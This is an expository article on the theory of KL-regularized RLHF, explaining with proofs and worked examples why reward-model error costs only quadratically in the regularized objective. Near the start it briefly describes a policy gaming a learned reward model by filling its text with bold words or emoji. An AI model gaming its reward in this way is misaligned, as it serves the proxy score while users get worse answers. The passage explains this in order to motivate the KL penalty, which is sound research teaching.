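# Why reward-estimation error enters squared in the suboptimality of KL-regularized policies

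## What is the KL-regularized objective, and what does it mean for reward error to enter squared?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to write answers that people prefer. Developers use it because they can recognize a good answer more easily than they can specify one in advance. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices and express them as a score, and the language model then learns to write answers with high scores. Because the score is only an estimate of what people want, the language model ends up worse than it would with a perfect score. How much worse depends on the size of the error in the score and on a penalty that most developers add for another reason, to keep the model from drifting too far from where it started. With this penalty, the shortfall grows with the square of the error, so a small error does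 very little harm.

### Prompts, responses and rewards

A user gives a language model a prompt, x, and the model returns a response, a. The model writes the response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that RLHF usually assigns one reward to the whole response, and that the response does not determine which prompt comes next. We can therefore treat the whole response as a single action. This setting is called a contextual bandit, in which the learner sees a context (the prompt), picks one action (the response), and receives a reward.

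A policy assigns each prompt a probability distribution over responses, so a language model with fixed weights is a policy. Each prompt can be analyzed separately, so we omit the prompt x from the formulas, write π(a) for the probability that policy π gives to response a, and average over prompts at the end.

Training starts from a fixed reference policy, π0. This is usually the model after instruction tuning, which teaches a raw text predictor to answer questions instead of merely continuing them.

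The true reward r(a) measures how good response a is. Nobody observes it directly, so developers fit a reward model r̂, usually an instruction-tuned language model with a small added layer that outputs a single number. The standard fitting method uses the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that a rater prefers response a to response b with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Developers choose the r̂ that makes the raters' recorded choices most probable. For example, a 73% preference for a over b corresponds to a reward difference of about 1.

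This formula depends only on differences between rewards. Adding 5 to the reward of every response leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged, as Lambert points out, so comparisons cannot determine the zero point of the reward scale. A sensible measure of reward error should also be unaffected by such a shift.

Instead of comparing responses, raters can give each one an absolute score. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, analyse absolute rewards and Bradley–Terry comparisons under the same objective. The two kinds of feedback differ in how one estimates r.

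### The penalty for leaving the reference policy

Training a policy to maximize r̂ with nothing to hold it back tends to go wrong. Human feedback covers a tiny fraction of the responses a model could write, and Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, give the example of a policy that fills its text with bold words or emoji because these happen to raise the learned reward. The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from π0. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence for this:

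KL(π‖π0) = Σ_a π(a) · log( π(a) / π0(a) )

The KL divergence of π from π0 averages, over responses drawn from π, the natural logarithm of how many times more probable each response is under π than under π0. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and π0 chooses each half the time. A policy that chooses A with probability 0.8 has a divergence of 0.8·log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2·log(0.2/0.5), which is about 0.19. A policy that always chooses A has a divergence of log 2, about 0.69. Swapping the arguments, so that π0 comes first, changes the 0.8 policy's divergence to 0.22. With π first, as in the formula, the divergence heavily penalizes responses that π produces often and π0 almost never. If π produces a response to which π0 gives probability zero, the divergence is infinite, so a policy with a finite penalty can only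 reweight responses that π0 could already produce.

The KL-regularized objective combines the reward and the penalty:

J(π) = E_π[r] − (1/η) · KL(π‖π0)

Here E_π[r] is the average true reward of the responses that π produces, and η > 0 is the inverse temperature. A larger η weakens the KL penalty and lets the policy move further from π0. Many practitioners, including Lambert, write β for 1/η, so a large β means a strong penalty. Since ηr appears in an exponential later, η must have units of 1/reward. Multiplying η by a squared reward error therefore gives units of reward, which is a useful check on formulas of this kind.

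Let A have reward 1 and B reward 0, with η = 1 and the same uniform π0. Staying at π0 gives J = 0.5. Always choosing A gives a reward of 1 but a KL penalty of 0.69, so J is 0.31. The policy that maximizes J chooses A with a probability between 0.5 and 1.

### The policy that maximizes the objective

The maximizer has a closed form. Weight each response by the exponential of its reward, starting from π0, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one:

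π*(a) = π0(a) · exp(η r(a)) / Z, where Z = Σ_a π0(a) · exp(η r(a))

This is the Gibbs policy for the reward r. The proof that it is optimal takes a few lines, and Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, give it in a form that yields more than optimality. Take any policy π and compute its divergence from π*. The logarithm of π*(a) is log π0(a) + η r(a) − log Z, so

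KL(π‖π*) = E_π[ log π(a) − log π0(a) − η r(a) + log Z ] = KL(π‖π0) − η E_π[r] + log Z

The first two terms on the right are exactly −η J(π). Rearranging gives

J(π) = (1/η) log Z − (1/η) KL(π‖π*)

This is the Gibbs variational formula with its remainder term kept. The term (1/η) log Z, where log Z is called the log-partition function, does not depend on π. The divergence KL(π‖π*) is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the unique maximizer of J, and the maximum value is (1/η) log Z.

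In the example, Z = (e + 1)/2 ≈ 1.86. The Gibbs policy chooses A with probability 0.731, and its value is J = log 1.86 ≈ 0.620, which is higher than both 0.5 for the reference policy and 0.31 for always choosing A.

At the Gibbs policy, the adjusted reward, r(a) − (1/η) log(π*(a)/π0(a)), has the same value for every response to a given prompt, which gives a quick way to recognize the optimum. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses this property. The adjusted reward is 1 − log(0.731/0.5) ≈ 0.620 for A and 0 − log(0.269/0.5) ≈ 0.620 for B. If one response had a higher adjusted reward, moving a little probability toward it would raise J. The common value is again (1/η) log Z.

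### Reward error and the suboptimality gap

In practice the developer has r̂ and not r. Training on r̂ with the same penalty leads, if the optimization succeeds, to the Gibbs policy for r̂:

π̂(a) = π0(a) · exp(η r̂(a)) / Ẑ

where Ẑ is the matching normalizing constant. This is the learned policy, and π*, the Gibbs policy for r, is the optimal policy. The reward error is the difference between the two rewards, Δ(a) = r̂(a) − r(a), for each response. Its spread ω is the largest minus the smallest value of Δ among the responses to the prompt. An estimate that is 5 too high on every response has Δ = 5 everywhere and ω = 0. It also does no harm at all, because the factor exp(5η) appears in both the numerator and Ẑ and cancels, leaving π̂ = π*.

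The suboptimality gap measures what the error costs:

gap = J(π*) − J(π̂)

Both terms use the true reward r; the estimate matters only through the policy it produced. Setting π = π̂ in the variational formula turns the gap into a single divergence, (1/η) KL(π̂‖π*). The claim is then

gap ≤ η ω² / 8

When each prompt x has its own spread ω(x), the average gap over prompts is at most η/8 times the average of ω(x)². Comparing the two policies using only the fact that π̂ is the best policy for r̂ gives the linear bound gap ≤ ω for a single prompt. Halving the error halves the linear bound but reduces the squared bound to a quarter of its value.

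The table uses the earlier example of two responses, A and B, with true rewards 1 and 0, η = 1 and a uniform π0. The estimate understates A's reward and overstates B's by the same amount.

| r̂(A) and r̂(B) | ω | π̂(A) | gap | ηω²/8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.4 | 0.646 | 0.0175 | 0.0200 |
| 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.690 | 0.0042 | 0.0050 |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.711 | 0.0010 | 0.00125 |

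Each halving of ω cuts the gap to roughly a quarter. The squared bound stays just above the gap, while the linear bound would allow losses of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1.

A small reward error moves the policy by an amount roughly proportional to the error. Because J is smooth and has zero slope at its maximizer π*, a small move away from π* lowers J only in proportion to the square of the move, so the loss scales roughly with the squared reward error. The factor 1/8 comes from the fact that a quantity whose values all lie within a range ω has a variance of at most ω²/4, and the bound is η/2 times that maximum.

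Without the KL penalty, the objective has no smooth peak. The best policy always returns the highest-scoring response, and a tiny error can change which response that is. If response A is truly better than B by 0.1 but the estimate puts B ahead by 0.01, the policy switches to B and loses 0.1, nearly as much as the 0.11 error in the estimated gap.

Zhao and colleagues prove a slightly different squared bound, in which the gap is at most η times the average of Δ² over the responses of a Gibbs policy for some reward between r and r̂. Wang and colleagues start their analysis from the same inequality. A single badly scored response can make ω large however rarely any policy produces it, whereas this average weights each response by its probability. However, the average also counts constant shifts in the reward, so with Δ = 5 everywhere the bound is 25η, although the gap is zero. The preceding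 step of Zhao and colleagues' lemma avoids this problem by subtracting the square of the average error, but they drop that term to get the simpler bound.

### The scope of the claim

The bound applies to J, the reward minus the KL penalty, but not to the raw reward E_π[r]. In the three rows of the table, the raw reward of π̂ is lower than that of π* by 0.085, 0.041 and 0.020, so the gap roughly halves each time the error halves. For someone who cares only about response quality and sees the KL term as just a training device, the loss is still first order in the reward error.

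The bound also takes Δ as given and does not involve the number of samples. A statement about data needs a separate argument that n ratings or comparisons make Δ small on the responses that matter, which may not be the ones raters saw. Zhao and colleagues first bound the gap by the squared error, then assume that the reference policy's responses represent the others well enough, and only then conclude that a gap of ε requires a number of samples proportional to 1/ε, whereas earlier analyses required 1/ε².

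Hong and colleagues study reward models that are too simple to represent the true reward, so a bias remains even with unlimited noiseless data. The Gibbs formula for π* still holds, because it depends on the true reward and not on the class of functions from which the developer picks an estimate. The bound also holds, but Δ does not go to zero.

The meaning of Δ also depends on what r represents. If r represents the raters' preferences, a small Δ means that the reward model predicts the raters well. But Lambert stresses that raters in a controlled setting are themselves a stand-in for the people who will use the model, and that optimizing hard against such a stand-in eventually makes the actual quality worse. To cover that failure, r has to be the quality users care about. Δ then includes the disagreement between raters and users, which could be large and which no comparison data from the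 same raters would reveal.

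## Why did earlier proofs give a linear bound, and how does strong convexity improve it?

The first theoretical work on RLHF with a KL penalty bounded the gap by the reward error rather than its square. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong et al., 2023) models RLHF as a contextual bandit with the objective J and derives how many human comparisons are needed to bring the gap below a chosen level. In its result, halving the gap takes about four times as many comparisons, the same factor as without the penalty. Its decomposition of the gap is correct, and the better proof reuses it. The bound is linear because a later step in the 2023 proof bounds two nearly equal quantities separately, when only their difference matters.

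### The older decomposition

Write Ĵ for the objective with the estimated reward in place of the true one:

Ĵ(π) = E_π[r̂] − (1/η) · KL(π‖π0)

The optimal policy π* maximizes J, and the learned policy π̂ maximizes Ĵ. Both objectives have the same KL penalty, so for any policy π they differ only by the average reward error, Ĵ(π) − J(π) = E_π[Δ].

To get from J(π*) to J(π̂), switch to the estimated reward, change the policy, and switch back to the true reward:

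J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

The left bracket equals −E_π*[Δ] and the right bracket equals E_π̂[Δ]. The middle bracket is never positive, because π̂ maximizes Ĵ. Dropping it gives

gap ≤ D, where D = E_π̂[Δ] − E_π*[Δ]

So the gap is at most the average error on the learned policy's responses minus the average error on the optimal policy's responses.

Xiong and colleagues did not simply drop the middle bracket. They computed it. Applied to r̂, the variational formula from the previous section reads Ĵ(π) = (1/η) log Ẑ − (1/η) KL(π‖π̂), so the middle bracket is −(1/η) KL(π*‖π̂), and

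gap = D − (1/η) · KL(π*‖π̂)

When Zhao and colleagues restated the older argument in 2024, they kept only the inequality gap ≤ D. (In their paper η multiplies the KL term, so their η corresponds to 1/η here.)

From this point, the older proofs bound the two averages in D separately. If the absolute error is at most m, each average is at most m in absolute value, so D is at most 2m, a bound linear in the error. The example from the previous section (true rewards 1 and 0, η = 1, uniform π0) shows how loose this bound is.

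| ω | E_π*[Δ] | E_π̂[Δ] | D | gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | −0.092 | −0.058 | 0.034 | 0.018 |
| 0.2 | −0.046 | −0.038 | 0.008 | 0.004 |
| 0.1 | −0.023 | −0.021 | 0.002 | 0.001 |

Each average shrinks roughly in proportion to the error. Their difference shrinks much faster, because a smaller error also brings the two policies closer together, and similar policies have similar average errors. In the last row, the averages are about 0.02 and differ by only 0.002. A proof that bounds each average separately cannot use this cancellation.

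### From a linear bound to a slow rate

Zhao and colleagues work out how many samples are needed if the bound on the gap is linear in the reward error. Suppose the rated responses come from π0, and no policy under consideration makes any response more than C times as probable as π0 does. Then the average of |Δ| under any of these policies is at most C times its average under π0. The average under π0 is at most the square root of the average squared error under π0, and with n samples, regression typically shrinks that squared error like 1/n. The bound on the gap therefore shrinks like C/√n, so it guarantees a gap of at most ε with on the order of C²/ε² samples.

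A gap that shrinks like 1/√n has the slow rate, and one that shrinks like 1/n has the fast rate. Making the gap ten times smaller takes a hundred times as much data at the slow rate and ten times as much at the fast rate.

Xiong and colleagues also had to deal with a statistical difficulty in E_π̂[Δ]. The error Δ and the policy π̂ both come from the same data, and π̂ favours precisely those responses that the estimate happens to overrate. Standard results about averages of independent samples do not cover this case. Their remedy was pessimism, which means subtracting an uncertainty margin from the estimate so that, with high probability, r̂ never exceeds r. Then Δ is never positive, E_π̂[Δ] is never positive either, and the proof can drop it:

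gap ≤ −E_π*[Δ] − (1/η) · KL(π*‖π̂)

The remaining average involves only the optimal policy, which does not depend on the data. But the proof drops the term that would have cancelled most of this average. If the margin lowered every reward by the same amount c, for example, the learned policy would equal the optimal one and the gap would be zero, but the right-hand side would be c. The KL term would also be zero, so it could not offset the c.

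They proved a similar rate for an online version, which collects new comparisons during training. If the reward model is linear in d features, the online version reaches a gap of ε after about d²/(γ²ε²) comparisons, up to logarithmic factors. Here γ comes from the Bradley–Terry model and shrinks as the range of possible rewards widens, because raters who almost always agree reveal little about the size of a reward difference.

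Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, found the same weakness in work on learning from fixed datasets. As far as they know, the earlier pessimistic analyses all split up the loss with the performance-difference lemma or a close relative of it. The lemma expresses the difference in value between two policies as an average advantage. Neither the lemma nor its relatives capture the curvature that the KL penalty gives the objective, even in a problem with a single decision.

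### Without a penalty, the linear bound is correct

The technique in the older proofs came from bandit problems without a penalty, where a linear bound is the best possible. As the previous section showed, when an estimate reverses the order of two responses, the reward lost can be almost as large as the estimation error, however small that error is. For example, an error of 0.001 can reverse two responses whose true rewards differ by just under 0.001.

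For a fixed pair of responses, a small enough error causes no suboptimality because it does not change their order. The linear bound describes the worst case over all pairs, which matters in practice because n samples leave errors of about 1/√n and cannot reliably rank responses whose rewards are closer than that. Zhao, Ji and colleagues note that any analysis of the unpenalized reward is subject to a lower bound on the order of 1/ε² samples.

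With the penalty, suppose η = 1, π0 is uniform, and response A is truly better than response B by 0.1. The optimal policy chooses A with probability 0.525. If the estimate overstates B by 0.1 relative to A, the two estimated rewards are equal and the learned policy chooses each response half the time. This shifts 0.025 of the probability from A to B and lowers J by about 0.00125. Without the penalty, a slightly larger error lowers expected reward by 0.1, 80 times as much.

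### The short proof of the squared bound

The proof needs a measure of how much the policy changes. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability:

TV = ½ · Σ_a |π̂(a) − π*(a)|

TV is the amount of probability one would have to move to turn one policy into the other, and it lies between 0 and 1. In the example above, TV is 0.025.

1. By the variational formula, the gap of any policy π is (1/η) KL(π‖π*), whether or not π is a Gibbs policy. Zhao and colleagues use the same identity when they prove that no algorithm can do much better than the fast rate, because there they have to handle whatever policy an arbitrary algorithm returns.

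2. The quantity D is a sum of two divergences. From the formulas for the two Gibbs policies,

log( π̂(a) / π*(a) ) = η Δ(a) − log(Ẑ/Z)

Averaged over responses from π̂, the left side is KL(π̂‖π*). Averaged over responses from π*, it is −KL(π*‖π̂). Subtracting the second average from the first removes the constant log(Ẑ/Z) and leaves

D = (1/η) · [ KL(π̂‖π*) + KL(π*‖π̂) ]

By step 1, the gap is the part of D that comes from KL(π̂‖π*). This agrees with the formula that Xiong and colleagues obtained.

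3. Pinsker's inequality states that the KL divergence between two distributions is at least 2·TV². Applying it to both divergences in step 2 gives

D ≥ (4/η) · TV²

4. D is also at most the spread of the error times the change of policy. Written out, D = Σ_a (π̂(a) − π*(a)) · Δ(a). Changing π* into π̂ moves an amount TV of probability from some responses to others, and moving one unit of probability changes the average error by at most ω, the difference between the largest and smallest error. Hence

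D ≤ ω · TV

Steps 3 and 4 together give (4/η)·TV² ≤ ω·TV, so

TV ≤ ηω/4

Putting this back into step 4 gives

gap ≤ D ≤ ηω²/4

The loss is at most the error times the change in policy, and the change in policy is at most proportional to the error, so the loss is at most proportional to the error squared. Without the KL penalty, the change in policy need not be proportional to the error, because a tiny error can move all of the probability at once. TV can then be 1, and step 4 gives only the linear bound D ≤ ω.

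In the table's first row, ω = 0.4 and the policy moves 0.085 of its probability, where the proof allows at most 0.1. D is 0.4 × 0.085 = 0.034, and the final bound is 0.04. The bound does not depend on the number of responses, the smallest probability under π0, or the range of the true rewards. It holds for errors of any size, although for a large error it may exceed the linear bound. The proof requires π̂ to be the exact Gibbs policy for r̂, because step 2 uses that policy's formula.

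Keeping the term that the 2024 restatement dropped tightens the bound by a factor of two. With that term, gap = D − (1/η) KL(π*‖π̂), which is at most ω·TV − (2/η)·TV² by step 4 and Pinsker's inequality. This expression is at most ηω²/8 for every value of TV, which gives the bound in the previous section. The squared bound therefore follows from the equation in the 2023 paper in two lines.

Xiong and colleagues even had a version of step 3. In their online algorithm, the current best policy generates the first response of each pair and a more exploratory policy generates the second. They limit how far the exploratory policy may diverge from the current one, based on how uncertain the reward difference between the two is. They prove that the optimal policy π* stays within this limit with high probability, so it cannot be far from the learned policy when the reward error is small. They used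 this result to choose which comparisons to collect, but not to tighten the rate.

### Flat peaks and sharp corners

The same result can be understood geometrically, starting from the first-order condition at the optimum. When a little probability moves from one response to another, J changes at a rate equal to the difference between their adjusted rewards. At π* the adjusted rewards are all equal, so a small move in any direction leaves J unchanged to first order.

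Without the KL penalty, the optimum is at a corner of the set of distributions, and the objective is not flat there. Moving an amount t of probability from the best response to another lowers the expected reward by t times the difference between their rewards, which is first order in t. The penalty keeps the optimum away from the corners, because π* gives some probability to every response that π0 can produce. Zhao, Ji and colleagues rely on this in their sketch of the fast rate, where they treat π* as if it were an unconstrained maximum.

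Strong convexity makes the peak curved. A function is strongly convex if it lies above each of its tangents by at least a fixed multiple of the squared distance from the point of contact. The KL divergence has this property by Pinsker's inequality. Zhao, Ji and colleagues conclude that J is strongly concave and that the gap can therefore be of order TV², or about 1/n.

This is a useful heuristic, but strong convexity alone gives only a lower bound on the loss. A policy at total variation distance TV from π* loses at least (2/η)·TV², and it could lose much more. Let η = 1, and suppose π* gives response B a probability of one in ten billion while another policy gives it one in a hundred. The total variation distance is about 0.01, so the guaranteed loss is 0.0002, but the actual loss is about 0.17. A small reward error cannot produce such a policy, because it multiplies the ratio between the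 probabilities of any two responses by at most exp(ηω).

In the four-step proof, strong convexity limits how far the reward error can move the policy. The error tilts the objective, and the more sharply the objective curves, the less this tilt shifts its peak. Step 4 then bounds the loss from above by multiplying that small shift by the error.

### The same argument as convex duality

Convex analysis packages the four steps into one general theorem. Treat the best attainable value of the objective as a function of the reward:

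F(r) = max over π of { E_π[r] − (1/η) KL(π‖π0) } = (1/η) log Z

This is the log-partition function divided by η. In the language of convex analysis, F is the convex conjugate of the penalty (1/η) KL(·‖π0). It is a convex function, and its derivative with respect to the reward of a response is the probability that the Gibbs policy gives to that response. The tangent to F at r̂ therefore has slope π̂, and its height at the true reward r is

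F(r̂) + E_π̂[r − r̂] = Ĵ(π̂) − E_π̂[Δ] = J(π̂)

Since F(r) = J(π*), the gap is the height of F above its own tangent:

gap = F(r) − F(r̂) − E_π̂[r − r̂]

In the table's first row, F(r̂) is 0.544, the tangent reaches 0.603 at the true reward, and F(r) is 0.620. The gap is the difference between the last two, 0.0175. The height of a convex function above a tangent is called a Bregman divergence. Zhao, Ji and colleagues write the gap in this form for a wider family of penalties, including some with no closed formula for the optimal policy.

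How high F can rise above a tangent depends on how strongly the penalty curves. If a penalty is strongly convex with modulus μ in some norm, its conjugate is smooth with constant 1/μ in the dual norm, which means that it rises above any tangent by at most 1/(2μ) times the squared distance. For probabilities the natural norm is L1, the sum of absolute differences, which is 2·TV. In this norm Pinsker's inequality becomes KL ≥ ½·(L1 distance)². The KL divergence therefore has modulus 1, and the penalty (1/η) KL has modulus 1/η. The dual of the L1 norm is the sup norm, the largest absolute value of the error over responses. The result is

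gap ≤ (η/2) · max_a |Δ(a)|²

When the penalty is weak, η is large, the penalty has little curvature, and the slope of F can change quickly. As the penalty vanishes, F becomes the maximum reward, which has a kink wherever two responses tie for best. At a kink, F rises linearly above its tangent, as in the case where the policy jumps from A to B.

Adding a constant to Δ does not change the policy's suboptimality, so we can centre the error to make its largest absolute value ω/2. The duality bound then becomes ηω²/8.

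### Who first obtained the fast rate

Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues used the duality argument in March 2023, before the analysis by Xiong and colleagues that December. In *Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration*, they applied it to an agent that explores an unknown environment by making its own path as unpredictable as possible. Their penalty is entropy, which amounts to the KL penalty with a uniform reference policy. They note that negative entropy is strongly convex in the L1 norm, take the smoothness of its conjugate from a 2009 paper by Kakade and colleagues, and bound the agent's loss by half the squared maximum estimation error, summed over the steps of an episode. If there is only one step and the reward replaces their value estimates, this is the bound (η/2)·max|Δ|² with η = 1.

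Their fast rate follows quickly from the squared bound. If an algorithm could sample any state and action at will, about 1/ε samples would reduce the largest error to about √ε, so the squared bound would give a suboptimality of about ε. Their agent has to reach each state by acting in the environment, so the proof needs a separate exploration phase, but the number of samples still grows only as 1/ε. To their knowledge, this was the first fast rate obtained through regularization.

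The faster rate for the KL-regularized objective does not contradict the 1/ε² lower bound for the plain reward. The penalty biases the policy, so getting within ε of the best plain reward requires shrinking the penalty along with ε. The sample count for the regularized problem is inversely proportional to the penalty's weight, so it then grows like 1/ε² again.

Zhao and colleagues proved the result for RLHF in November 2024. According to them, a 2017 paper by Neu, Jonsson and Gómez had left the statistical case for entropy regularization open, and RLHF theory since then had included the KL term in the objective but analysed it with the tools of ordinary bandits. They showed that on the order of η/ε samples are enough when raters give absolute scores, and extended the result to Bradley–Terry comparisons, where the sample count also contains a factor e^B, with B the largest possible reward.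 They differentiate the gap with respect to the reward error and apply the mean value theorem, rather than using the conjugate function. This gives an average of squared errors, whereas the duality argument gives a maximum.

They say they were the first to prove a 1/ε sample complexity for KL-regularized contextual bandits. The two claims to be first are compatible. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) credits Tiapkin and colleagues with first demonstrating the fast rate, in exploration without rewards, and Zhao and colleagues with establishing it for bandits that learn from a fixed dataset, under a strong assumption about what the data cover. The central inequality, that a strongly convex penalty makes the loss quadratic in the error, comes from the paper by Tiapkin and colleagues and the convex analysis it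 drew on.

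## What is the exact loss from a given reward error?

The bound ηω²/8 is the same whether the reward estimate is wrong on one rare response or on half of the policy's output, although the loss is far larger in the second case. An exact formula for the loss accounts for this difference by replacing the spread of the error with its variance, averaged over the policies between π* and π̂.

### From the log-partition function to a variance

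The gap is the height of F above its tangent at the estimated reward:

gap = F(r) − F(r̂) − E_π̂[r − r̂], where F(u) = (1/η) log E_π0[exp(ηu)]

We compute this height by moving in a straight line from the true reward to the estimate. The reward r + tΔ equals r at t = 0 and r̂ at t = 1. Its Gibbs policy is the interpolating policy π_t, which starts at π* and ends at π̂. We write F_t for F(r + tΔ) and Z_t for the normalizing constant of π_t.

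1. Differentiating the logarithm gives Σ_a π0(a) · exp(η(r(a) + tΔ(a))) · Δ(a) / Z_t, which is the average error under the current policy. So the slope is

dF_t/dt = E_{π_t}[Δ]

2. Differentiating the formula for π_t shows how fast each probability changes:

dπ_t(a)/dt = η · π_t(a) · (Δ(a) − E_{π_t}[Δ])

Responses with an above-average error gain probability, and the others lose it.

3. Differentiating the slope and substituting step 2 gives the curvature:

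d²F_t/dt² = η · Σ_a π_t(a) · Δ(a) · (Δ(a) − E_{π_t}[Δ]) = η · Var_{π_t}(Δ)

Here Var_{π_t}(Δ) is the variance of the error over responses from π_t, the average squared distance between the error and its own mean.

4. In this notation the gap is F_0 − F_1 plus the slope at t = 1. Integration by parts turns that into

gap = η · ∫₀¹ t · Var_{π_t}(Δ) dt

The factor t appears because J is flat at its maximum. At π_t the adjusted rewards are equal for the reward r + tΔ, so for the true reward r they equal a constant minus tΔ(a). At t = 0 they are all the same, so a small first step away from π* does not change J to first order. Further along the path, the policy keeps moving probability toward overrated responses, whose disadvantage grows in proportion to t, so each step lowers J more than the one before. For a small error, the loss halfway along the path is about a quarter of the final loss.

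The same steps give the quantities in the decomposition by Xiong and colleagues. The difference D between the two average errors is η ∫₀¹ Var_{π_t}(Δ) dt. The term they subtract from it, (1/η) KL(π*‖π̂), is the same integral with weight 1 − t, which leaves the gap with weight t. If the variance hardly changes along the path, the gap is about half of D.

### The loss from a small error

When the error is small, the policy barely moves and the variance stays close to its value at π*. The integral of t from 0 to 1 is one half, so

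gap ≈ (η/2) · Var_π*(Δ)

The approximation is accurate when the product ηω is small. The interpolating policy gives each response between exp(−ηω) and exp(ηω) times its probability under π*, so the variance can change by at most the same factor. The true gap is therefore within a factor of exp(ηω) of the approximation. When ηω = 0.1, the approximation is off by at most about 11%.

Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, proved a version of this formula for problems with sequential decisions. As the number of samples n grows, the expected loss approaches a constant divided by n. The constant is the variance of the estimated values, weighted by the Fisher information matrix of the optimal policy and multiplied by 1/(2β) = η/2, where β = 1/η. For a single decision, weighting an error vector Δ by this matrix gives exactly Var_π*(Δ), so the coefficient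 is again η/2. Liu compared the predicted constant with the measured loss on seven small test problems, whose constants span four orders of magnitude. With a million samples for each state-action pair and 3,000 simulated datasets per problem, the two agreed to within 2.1%.

### Errors of offset and errors of scale

A constant error causes no loss, because adding the same number to every value does not change the variance. The constant can differ between prompts, because each prompt has its own variance. Comparisons determine the reward except for this constant, which has no effect on the policy.

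In their analysis of preference feedback, Zhao and colleagues bound the average of (Δ(a) − Δ(b))², the squared error in the estimated reward difference, over independent responses a and b from the same policy. This average is exactly twice the variance of Δ under that policy, so a good fit to the comparisons controls the quantity in the loss formula. In their proof, they subtract an offset b(x) from the error for each prompt, equal to the average error on that prompt.

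A scale error, however, does cause a loss. Suppose r̂ = c · r with c > 0. The learned policy is then the Gibbs policy for the true reward at inverse temperature cη. For example, overstating every reward difference by 20% has the same effect as training on the true reward with η set 20% too high. By the small-error formula, the loss is about (η/2) · (c − 1)² · Var_π*(r).

### Where the constant 1/8 comes from

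If all the values of Δ lie in an interval of length ω, their average squared distance from the midpoint is at most (ω/2)², and the variance is never larger than that. So Var_{π_t}(Δ) ≤ ω²/4 for every t, and

gap ≤ η · (ω²/4) · ∫₀¹ t dt = ηω²/8

This argument uses the smoothness of F, whose curvature in the direction Δ is at most ηω²/4. It gives the same constant as the argument that uses Pinsker's inequality, without bounding how far the policy moves.

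Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result about bounded random variables, gives the bound in one step. Since exp(ηr) = exp(ηr̂) · exp(−ηΔ), the two normalizing constants satisfy Z = Ẑ · E_π̂[exp(−ηΔ)]. Substituting this into the Bregman form gives a second exact formula, which involves no path:

gap = (1/η) · log E_π̂[ exp( −η · (Δ − E_π̂[Δ]) ) ]

By Hoeffding's lemma, the logarithm on the right is at most η²ω²/8 for any variable that stays within an interval of length ω. Dividing by η gives the bound.

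No smaller constant would work for all problems. Suppose two responses have equal true rewards, π0 is uniform, η = 1, and the estimated reward is 0.2 higher for one response than for the other. The optimal policy gives each response probability 1/2, which maximizes the variance of the reward error. The gap is 0.004975 and the bound is 0.005. Their ratio approaches 1 as the error shrinks.

The bound also limits what a developer loses by not training at all. The reference policy π0 is the Gibbs policy for a constant reward. If the true rewards lie between 0 and 1, the error of that constant has a spread of at most 1, so the gap of π0 is at most η/8. For rewards 1 and 0 with η = 1 and a uniform π0, the gap is 0.620 − 0.5 = 0.120, just under the limit of 0.125. Liu proves the counterpart for sequential problems, with a limit of H³/(8β), where H is the effective number of steps. When the penalty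 is strong enough, the limit is below the accuracy the developer wants, so the developer needs no reward data.

### A worked example

In the earlier example, with true rewards 1 and 0, η = 1 and a uniform π0, the optimal policy chooses A with probability 0.7311. If the reward model estimates the difference between the rewards of A and B as 1.2 instead of 1, the learned policy chooses A with probability 0.7685.

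For two responses, the variance of the error is ω² · p · (1 − p), where p is the probability of A. Along the path it falls from 0.00786 at π* to 0.00749 halfway and 0.00712 at π̂. Simpson's rule approximates the integral of t · Var from the values at the start, the middle and the end:

(0 + 4 × 0.5 × 0.00749 + 0.00712) / 6 ≈ 0.0037

Computing (1/η) KL(π̂‖π*) directly gives the same number.

| Estimated difference | gap | (η/2)·Var_π*(Δ) | ηω²/8 | linear bound ω |
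| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 | 0.0037 | 0.0039 | 0.0050 | 0.2 |
| 1.1 | 0.00095 | 0.00098 | 0.00125 | 0.1 |

The linear bound is 54 times the actual loss in the first row and 105 times the actual loss in the second. The squared bound is about a third larger than the actual loss in both rows, because π* chooses A 73% of the time, which puts the variance below its maximum of ω²/4.

The loss also depends on the direction of the error. An estimated difference of 0.8 is off by the same 0.2 but gives a loss of 0.0042 instead of 0.0037. Understating A's lead moves the policy toward an even split, where the variance of the error is largest, while overstating it moves the policy toward certainty, where the variance is small.

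This asymmetry is large when the errors are large. Estimated differences of 3 and −1 are both wrong by 2, and the small-error formula gives 0.39 for each. The actual loss is 0.17 for the estimate of 3, which exaggerates A's lead, and 0.46 for the estimate of −1, which reverses the order. The second loss exceeds 0.39, so (η/2) · Var_π*(Δ) is an approximation and not an upper bound. The upper bound ηω²/8, which is 0.5 here, holds in both cases.

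### The published versions

The published lemmas differ in which policy they average over, whether they use the variance or the mean square of the error, and the constant factor.

Zhao and colleagues obtain their version (Lemma 3.9 in their paper) from the mean value theorem, which states that the total change of a smooth function equals its rate of change at some intermediate point. The loss grows along the path at the rate η · t · Var_{π_t}(Δ), so the theorem gives

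gap = η · t · Var_{π_t}(Δ) for some t between 0 and 1

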